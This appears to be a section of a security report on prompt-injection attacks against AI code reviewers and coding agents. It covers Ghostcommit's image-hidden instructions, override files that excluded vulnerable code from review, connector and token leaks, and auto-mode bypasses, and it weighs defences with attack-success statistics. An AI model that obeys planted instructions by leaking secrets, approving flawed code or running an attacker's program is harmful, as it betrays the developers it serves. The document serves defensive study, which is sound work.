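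DeepKeep, an AI security vendor, reported a related weakness in July 2026. According to IT-Online's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026), models that refused an instruction in plain text followed it when DeepKeep placed it in an image. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page, and the model also added a login system with an administrator account that the attacker could use. DeepKeep names two OpenAI and two Anthropic models as susceptible and says success rates varied, but the article gives no figures. DeepKeep also made text that a model could read but text-recognition software couldn't, so a scanner that relies on such software would miss some attacks.

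If DeepKeep is right, a reviewer that starts reading images also becomes easier to attack, because a stranger can then give it instructions in an image, which it resists less well than instructions in text.

Some attacks leave nothing in the repository for reviewers to find. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network, a security research group. The repository contained normal setup instructions and no malicious code, but a package failed on first use and displayed a command to fix the problem. When an agent such as Claude Code ran it, the command downloaded the attacker's program and gave the attacker control of the machine with the developer's privileges. The researchers recommend that agents show what a command will execute, not just the command itself. An equivalent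 for Ghostcommit would be a warning before an agent follows instructions from an image.

### The same model in different tools

The researchers planted secrets for the agent to find and ran each combination of coding tool and model ten times. An agent could leak the secrets, redact them or refuse the instruction. NSFOCUS reports that Cursor and Antigravity, Google's code editor for working with agents, leaked secrets with several models, while Claude Code explicitly refused. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) adds that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet followed the instruction in Cursor and Antigravity but refused it in Claude Code.

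Because the model was the same, the difference must come from the software around it, often called the harness. A harness supplies the standing instructions, controls which files the model sees and how they are labelled, and sets which actions need approval. Any of these could have made the model more likely to refuse. ASSET compared whole products, which differ in all these ways at once, so the results can't show which feature protected Claude Code. An explicit refusal suggests that the model saw the instruction and rejected it, not that the image failed to load.

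Harnesses also affect how well models do ordinary work. The investor Tunguz, in *aftermarket harnesses*, cites tests by the security company Endor Labs in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced working code 61.5% of the time in OpenAI's own Codex and 87.2% of the time in Cursor. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 87.2% in Claude Code and 91.1% in Cursor. Both models did better in Cursor, yet Cursor leaked secrets where Claude Code refused. Endor Labs and ASSET measured different things with different models, so these results don't prove that a harness that makes an agent more capable also makes it more obedient to planted text, but they show that a team can't infer one from the other.

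NSFOCUS concludes that the tool's design matters more than the model's training, but the evidence supports only a narrower claim, that a model that behaves well in one tool won't necessarily behave well in another. A vendor's published test of a model's resistance to prompt injection may therefore be a poor guide to how the model will behave in another company's product.

Ten runs are enough to reveal a large difference between two tools. If one tool leaked all ten times and another never did, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But ten runs can't show that a tool is safe. A tool that leaks in a quarter of runs still has about a 6% chance of refusing ten times in a row (0.75^10), and one that leaks in 5% of runs has about a 60% chance. As with Claude's refusals at Datadog, a reworded attack might also succeed more often.

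The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a successful attack on Claude Code (running Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8) and Codex (running GPT-5.5). The institute, which studies AI policy, spread planted text through a library's source code and had the agents check the library for security problems. Both agents ran the attacker's code in automatic modes that needed no special configuration. The attack used no instruction file, connector or image, so a team that chose Claude Code because of ASSET's results would still need to limit what the agent can reach.

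### What changes after the merge

Copilot reads instruction files from the head branch, so a planted file can influence the review of the change that adds it. But Ghostcommit only needs the change to be merged, after which the planted file has the same standing as the project's own guidance.

Many safeguards in the earlier cases, such as the write-access checks on Copilot's coding agent and Anthropic's action, control who can start the agent. They don't stop an attack after a merge, because a trusted developer starts the agent, possibly months after the attacker closed their account, and the instruction comes from a file the project has accepted.

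If Tidebook merged such a file in March, the instruction could affect a maintainer's Cursor agent in April, a volunteer's agent working on a fork in June and an automated agent on a runner in September. Each agent would hold different secrets and give the attack another chance to work. The attacker can't choose when any of them runs, but doesn't have to do anything while waiting.

The effect can also spread beyond one project. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) studies how coding tools give text from a repository more authority than it deserves. In one of its attacks, Gemini followed a forged policy and saved text to the user's global memory file, outside the project's folder. Deleting the planted file from the repository wouldn't remove the saved text from the developer's computer.

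An attacker can also use plain-text instructions to hide a flaw from an AI reviewer. In another experiment in the same paper, a pull request added vulnerable code and a file that overrode the project's AGENTS.md and excluded the folder containing that code from review. OpenAI's Codex found no vulnerabilities and approved the pull request, although the review workflow's own prompt hadn't changed. Without the override file, Codex reported the flaw in the same code and asked for changes. If a flaw gets into a project this way, it remains after someone removes the override file.

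Deleting the instruction file from the default branch does not fully clean up after Ghostcommit. Older branches and forks keep their copies, and an agent working in one of them would still read the instruction. A project also has to replace any secrets that an agent may have written into its code, because the repository's history preserves them. Images that an instruction file refers to need the same care as the file itself, since someone could replace the picture later without changing the text.

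### Disclosure to the vendors, and checking a reviewer's coverage

ThreatCluster's *Ghostcommit Attack Exploits AI Reviewers to Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that ASSET disclosed its findings to the affected vendors. Ghostcommit has no CVE because, according to Hyrax, it isn't a flaw in one product. The reviewer skips images, the project accepts a convention and the coding agent follows it, each roughly as its maker intended.

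Vendors can at any time change which files a hosted reviewer reads by default, so teams should test the version they use. A maintainer can open a pull request with a diagram that clearly contradicts the written description, for example by giving the new function a different name, and let the automatic review run without pointing the reviewer to the diagram. If the review reports the contradiction, the reviewer read the image. If it doesn't, the reviewer may have skipped the image or treated the mismatch as too minor to report, so the maintainer should check the product's list of excluded files and try again with a more serious contradiction.

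## What the cases share, where they differ, and which safeguards would have stopped them

The table applies the four questions from the Tidebook example to the seven cases. The row on browser tools uses Rehberger's tests on Devin, the best-documented attacks of that kind.

| Case | What the attacker could write | What access the agent held | What it could do without asking | How the result got back |
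|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot code review | Title, description and diff; possibly instruction files | Read-only token for one repository, plus the keys of any added connectors | Use every enabled connector tool, limited to reading | Review comment (inferred; no known theft) |
| Browser tools (Devin) | A web page and a GitHub issue | Secrets stored on Devin's machine | Run commands and open any site | Web requests |
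| Comment and Control | A pull request title, or an issue and its comments | Model keys and GitHub tokens | Run shell commands | Comments, logs and a commit on GitHub |
| Claude Code's GitHub Action | Issues and pull requests, in one case including CLAUDE.md | Model key, GitHub token and often the means to request a stronger one | Use the tools the workflow allowed, including a shell at Cline | Edited issues, comments and run logs |
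| Azure DevOps connector | Hidden text in a pull request description | The reviewer's own account, across projects | Use every tool, with auto-approve on | Pull request comment |
| CodeRabbit | A settings file and a program in the attacker's own repository | Credentials for the whole service | Run the program outside the sandbox | Web request |
| Ghostcommit | An instruction file and an image, later merged | The developer's .env file | Read project files and write code | Secrets inside published code |

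In every row, a program with access to something valuable processed material from a person who lacked that access, and it could act before anyone checked. For most of the products, the vendor can't simply close the return path, because reviewers have to post comments and coding agents have to write code. Only the thefts from Devin and CodeRabbit used a web request that the task didn't require.

### Where the cases differ

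Anyone could start Cline's agent by opening an issue, so a check on who starts the agent would have kept strangers from starting it. That check would not have stopped the Azure DevOps attack, Ghostcommit or Guan's attack on Copilot, because in each of them a trusted person started the agent, which then read the attacker's text. Those three attacks call for a rule limiting whose text the agent may read.

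How much could be lost depended on what the agent's credentials could access, and a better model would not have changed that access. A workflow's token usually covers one repository, a senior reviewer's account may cover several projects, and CodeRabbit's private key worked for more than 80,000 installations.

CodeRabbit's server ran the attacker's code without relying on a model's output. The same was true of six of the eight projects that hackerbot-claw attacked, and the prt-scan campaign didn't need an AI agent either. In those two campaigns, investigators traced stolen credentials to a real attacker. Nearly all the successful prompt injections come from researchers, except for the rehearsal that Microsoft saw on a copied project and, probably, the Cline theft. Thieves may prefer to exploit the old workflow mistakes because they don't have to manipulate a model to do so. A project that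 protects only its model leaves open the route that known thieves have used most.

Loosened settings explain some cases. Cline let every GitHub user start its agent, Manifold tested with auto-approve on, and strangers could reach the credentials of Claude Code Security Review only where a project had chosen a riskier trigger. But no customer setting would have kept Amiet out of CodeRabbit's server, and the reviewers that missed Ghostcommit's image skipped images by default. Cline's choice is also hard to call careless, because Anthropic's own example for sorting issues waived the same check on who can start the agent.

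### Narrow, short-lived tokens

OWASP recommends credentials that cover only the current task and expire soon after it. If Manifold's agent had held a token for only one project, it could not have started the payments pipeline or opened the confidential wiki page. Narrower tokens would have limited Guan's attacks less, because those attacks also took model keys. Quick expiry helps mainly against an attacker who steals a token to use later. It does little when the agent misuses the token during the job, so a token's scope matters more than its lifetime.

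GitLost, an attack that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026, shows the same problem in a system that GitHub had designed to withstand prompt injection. According to Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, a vendor's guide, the researchers used a public issue to steer an agent that could read other repositories, including private ones, and post a public comment. The other layers of the design didn't make up for a credential that gave the agent too much read access.

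The drawbacks are lost context and, in Azure DevOps, possibly extra accounts to manage. Some misuse is also possible with even the narrowest token. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. For example, an agent can use a token that allows comments to post a stolen password as well as a helpful finding.

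### Keeping secrets out of the job that reads outside text

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a stricter design for Agentic Workflows, which runs agents such as Copilot, Claude Code and Codex on GitHub's runners. GitHub's engineers assume that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. In an ordinary workflow, every program on the runner can see the same environment variables and configuration files, so the engineers put the agent in its own container. Another container, the MCP gateway, starts the connectors and alone holds their credentials. A proxy holds the model key and forwards the agent's requests to the model.

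An agent in this position has no key to print, whatever command an attacker persuades it to run. That would have prevented the credential thefts in Comment and Control, including the one from Copilot's connector, and the leaks that RyotaK and Microsoft found in Claude Code's action. CodeRabbit's repaired sandbox uses the same idea, though it still holds one repository token. The design would have helped less at Cline, where the attacker could reach the publishing credentials through a shared cache. It wouldn't have prevented the Manifold case, because an agent can misuse a connector without seeing its password.

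GitHub acknowledges "a fundamental trade-off between security and utility", since a coding agent needs compilers, scripts and the repository. It gives the agent read-only access to the runner's files and hides selected folders by placing empty ones over them. The agent keeps its tools, but the protection depends on GitHub choosing the right folders to hide.

GitHub offers a simpler separation for Copilot's coding agent. According to GitHub's guide for administrators, secrets for agents are stored separately from secrets for ordinary workflows, and Copilot can't read the workflow secrets. Projects that run their own reviewer can do something similar by running it in a job without deployment keys.

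### A separate step that carries out a limited list of actions

In Agentic Workflows, the agent can read from GitHub but can only propose changes. A connector called safe outputs stores the proposals until the agent has exited. Fixed rules then discard any kind of action that the workflow's author didn't permit, limit the number of permitted actions (to three pull requests, for example) and remove things like web addresses and secrets from the text. GitHub's *Threat Detection* adds an automatic check for injection attempts, leaked secrets and malicious code. A separate job with its own permissions makes the changes only after these checks.

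If Manifold's agent had been limited to a list of allowed actions, the pipeline run would have failed, because no sensible author would put it on a reviewer's list. The public comment is harder to stop, because GitLost's list allowed it, which is how the data could get out. A filter for secrets might not catch the data either, since Microsoft's researchers and the ASSET group each got past one.

It therefore matters how much information a permitted output can carry. In Datadog's sample workflow, the agent picks one of three labels, which conveys at most about 1.6 bits per run (log₂ 3). The 40-character token in the Tidebook example contains about 238 bits, so an attacker would need at least 151 runs to extract it through labels. A single review comment could carry the whole token. Code review is difficult to protect by limiting output because a reviewer mainly produces free text. A project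 could restrict the reviewer to a fixed list of findings, but developers would lose the explanations that make a review useful.

This approach also takes more setup than a single job and delays the result. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) was still a working draft on 1 October, so the details may change.

### Tool allowlists

An allowlist gives the agent only the tools named on it. Without a shell, Cline's agent could not have installed Khan's package. A short list of tools also limited the possible damage at ambient-code/platform.

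An allowlist works only if the software enforces it. Gemini CLI ignored one of its operators' restrictions, and Claude Code ran some file-reading commands without approval, which was enough for RyotaK's attack. OWASP also advises teams to pin tool definitions, so that a connector can't change what a tool does after approval, and to check what the agent passes to each tool, since it may include secrets. An allowlist wouldn't have stopped Ghostcommit, because that attack used only the ability to read files and write code, and a coding agent needs both.

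Removing a reviewer's tools makes it less accurate. The reviewer that dropped its false warning about a missing product did so only because it could look outside the diff.

### Human approval for each action

Approval prompts might have exposed Manifold's attack, but people who have to approve many actions often approve dangerous ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic published in August. In the test, 1,053 paid developers worked through a session in which one permission prompt was replaced by a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode, which uses a classifier instead of a person to judge the agent's actions, would have blocked 89%.

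Anthropic published the comparison while making auto mode the default, and paid testers may be less careful in a test session than on their own computers. Still, that carelessness seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. An approval step that catches about one in seven dangerous commands gives little protection.

Approval probably works better when it is rare and comes at an important step. By default, GitHub doesn't run workflows on pull requests that Copilot opens until someone with write access approves them. GitHub also advises administrators to name code owners, who must approve edits to particular files, for the files that configure Copilot and its connectors. If a project had applied the same rule to AGENTS.md, a code owner would have had to approve Ghostcommit's change before the merge, but would still have had to open the picture to spot the attack.

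### Network limits

A list of permitted addresses would have blocked the web requests that carried data from Devin and CodeRabbit. It would not have stopped the thefts in Comment and Control, the Azure DevOps attack or Ghostcommit, because the stolen data travelled through the code host, which the agent had to reach to do its work.

How well a network limit works also depends on where it is enforced. Copilot's firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its shell. In Agentic Workflows, GitHub connects the agent's container to the firewall through a private network and runs connectors behind a gateway. GitHub intends this boundary to hold even if an attacker runs arbitrary code inside the container. The firewall also logs destinations, which helps investigators after an attack.

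The allowlist has to be maintained. A build that needs a new package site fails until somebody adds the address, and each added address is another place that might accept an upload.

### Filtering and marking untrusted text

Stripping HTML comments would have stopped Manifold's attack and Guan's attack on Copilot in the form they took, with almost no downside. It would not stop instructions in visible text. Spotlighting would label such instructions without removing them, though Microsoft's server didn't apply it to pull request descriptions.

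Other systems use labels to control the software around the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions Microsoft's FIDES, which relies on information flow control. Such a system tracks where data came from and refuses certain combinations, such as posting publicly after reading a private page, even if the model is completely fooled. GitHub wrote in March that it planned similar rules for Agentic Workflows, based on whether a repository is public and on the role of a text's author. Such a rule, if set correctly, would have blocked GitLost's comment.

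Rules that limit whose pull requests an AI reviews are a problem for open-source projects, whose most useful contributions may come from strangers. Agentic Workflows block pull requests from forks by default, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, so a project that wants outsiders' changes reviewed has to loosen that default.

Anthropic has evaluated a different kind of filter, called a probe, which checks tool results for text that looks like a planted instruction. In a coding test, probes reduced successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 from 0.56% of attempts to 0.18%. A pull request title that a workflow pastes straight into the prompt isn't a tool result, so a probe might not check the text that Guan used.

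### Models trained to resist injection

Developers also train models to ignore planted instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker the company built that improves by playing against other models. OpenAI uses the attacks to make new models more robust. Its latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used tests.

The best public figures for 2026 come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, published in July, and from Gray Swan, a company that tests models for security weaknesses. Gray Swan ran a public competition with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, with at least one attack succeeding against every model (the full paper is Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).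 A later benchmark, IPI, builds on the competition with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models.

Gray Swan has since started a public record of results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's prompt injection figures. Willison's post about auto mode includes a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. In the table, "scenarios" means the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

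| Source | Model and setting | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, IPI benchmark | Opus 5, no added safeguards | 1, then 15 | 0.2%, then 2.0% |
| Anthropic, IPI benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol, public service | 1, then 15 | 3.1%, then 20.0% |
| Anthropic, coding | Opus 5 with extended thinking, no probes | 200 per scenario | 0.56% of attempts; 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Anthropic, coding | Opus 5 with extended thinking and probes | 200 per scenario | 0.18% of attempts; 4 of 40 scenarios |
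| Anthropic, browser | Opus 5 with extended thinking, no safeguards | 10 per scenario | 3.70% of attempts; 11 of 129 scenarios |
| Anthropic, browser | Opus 5 with auto mode | 10 per scenario | None in 129 scenarios |
| Willison, on Trajectory Labs | Claude Code with auto mode | 720 over 72 scenarios | None |
| iAfrica, on Gray Swan | Gemini 4 Argon | Up to 15 | 2.3% |
| iAfrica, on Gray Swan | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model | Up to 15 | 94.3% |

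The rows can't be ranked because the attacks, tasks and safeguards all differ. In the IPI comparison, Anthropic tested its own models without extra protection, while other companies' public services may have had some. VentureBeat pointed out that results for the earlier Opus 4.8 also varied widely by setting, from about 7% of attempts in coding to over 30% in a browser. Newer models may do better than Opus 5. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Sol a 97.13% score for resisting indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*), but without the number of attempts and the type of attack, we can't infer much about a code reviewer from that score.

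### Why a low rate can still be too high

An outsider can make 100 attempts by editing one pull request. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Repeated attack attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for the older Opus 4.5 of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate would have reached about 99% by the hundredth. Opus 5's coding result follows the same pattern. If every attempt had a 0.56% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but only 13 broke. Because attacks succeed repeatedly on some tasks and almost never on others, an attacker gains most by finding a weak workflow.

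Anthropic argues that its coding test favours the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the target's setup and risk detection when they retry. That is a fair point about a private company's assistant, but it fits public repositories badly. Anyone can read a public repository's workflow file, copy the repository and rehearse there unseen, as the attacker that Microsoft observed apparently did. Attackers can also try many projects once each. If 0.2% of attempts worked, one attempt on each of 10,000 open workflows would succeed about 20 times.

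Zero successful attacks in a test also doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. If Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts were independent, they would rule out only a rate above roughly 0.4%, at 95% confidence. To keep an attacker's chance of success below 1% over 1,000 attempts, the rate would have to be about 0.001%. Showing that would take around 300,000 failed attacks in a row, which is more attempts than the whole public competition produced against 13 models.

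### Stronger models or restricted access

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is optimistic in its title, and Anthropic's staff have spoken of "defeating the lethal trifecta". There is good evidence for this view. In the browser test without safeguards, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 31.5% with Opus 4.8 to 3.7% with Opus 5, and auto mode brought it to zero. Training also protects people who never open a settings page, whereas restrictions stop working when a busy team turns them off.

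The best argument for relying on the model is that removing its credentials doesn't prevent a bad verdict. Tidebook could remove every credential from its reviewer and still merge a backdoor on the reviewer's recommendation, so the defence against that has to come from the model's judgement or a person's.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which Microsoft's advice echoes, argues for restricting access. Until research lets developers reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties in one session: exposure to untrusted text, sensitive access, and the power to change things or communicate outside. An agent that needs all three must be supervised by a person or some other reliable check. The limit is attractive because it still holds when an attack uses wording that no tester has thought of.

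A reviewer of strangers' pull requests always reads untrusted text, so it has to give up either access to private data or the ability to communicate externally without approval. On a public project with GitHub's design, it could run without secrets, read only public code and post comments freely. If it could also read the private issue tracker, a person would have to approve each comment. Meta also allows an agent to change its permissions partway through a task, for instance by permanently losing its outside connections before it opens private data. A reviewer could fetch a public dependency's documentation, disconnect, and read the internal tickets, but it would have to leave its findings where only colleagues could see them.

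Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answer, which includes a false approval. The software and settings meant to limit an agent can also fail, as they did with GitLost, Gemini CLI's ignored setting and the Read tool outside Claude Code's sandbox.

Rehberger's attack on auto mode, published within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, is evidence against relying on the model. He got Claude Code to run hostile code while it handled an ordinary request. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports success rates of 60% to 80% for three versions, with only five runs each. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that in a few runs Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the clean-up. Willison later agreed with a reader that this wasn't classic prompt injection, because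 the model never followed a planted instruction. A model could therefore score perfectly on every injection test and still run an attacker's program. Anthropic told Rehberger that the product was working as designed and, in his paraphrase, that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* also suggests that prompt injection remains unsolved. It claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider in realistic office tasks. However, PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, and the benchmark's claim to be the only one known to break Gemini 4 Carbon conflicts with Gray Swan's tracker, which lists that model as compromised 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks.

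The two sides differ most on whether an agent with all three properties may run unattended because attacks on it rarely succeed. For a public code reviewer, the restrictive side has the better argument. Attackers can test their attacks for free, and a stolen release key can harm thousands of users, so a small but unknown success rate isn't very reassuring. On a developer's own machine, with a trusted project and no outside contributors, auto mode may well be safer than a person who has stopped reading the prompts. Willison accepts that point but still wants agents to run where they have no data or tools that could cause harm if misused.

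### The case for connectors that are on by default

Security reports seldom consider the downsides of safeguards that switch everything off. A reviewer without context raises false alarms, and developers who see enough of them stop reading the reviews. Most teams never change their settings, so a useful connector that is off by default will stay off for most of them. Teams that want it may build their own version, which can be insecure, as Cline's workflow was. A connector that the vendor turns on by default can be safer than a homemade one if the vendor has chosen its limits well.

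Copilot's two default connectors fit that argument fairly closely, since on a public project their limits leave little for a stranger to gain.

The argument is much weaker for the connectors that reviews inherited from the coding agent, because nobody had decided that their keys were suitable to use alongside a stranger's text. GitHub could have left its own two connectors on and asked an administrator to confirm each of the others. This would have taken teams a few minutes, and only for connectors whose keys somebody ought to check anyway.
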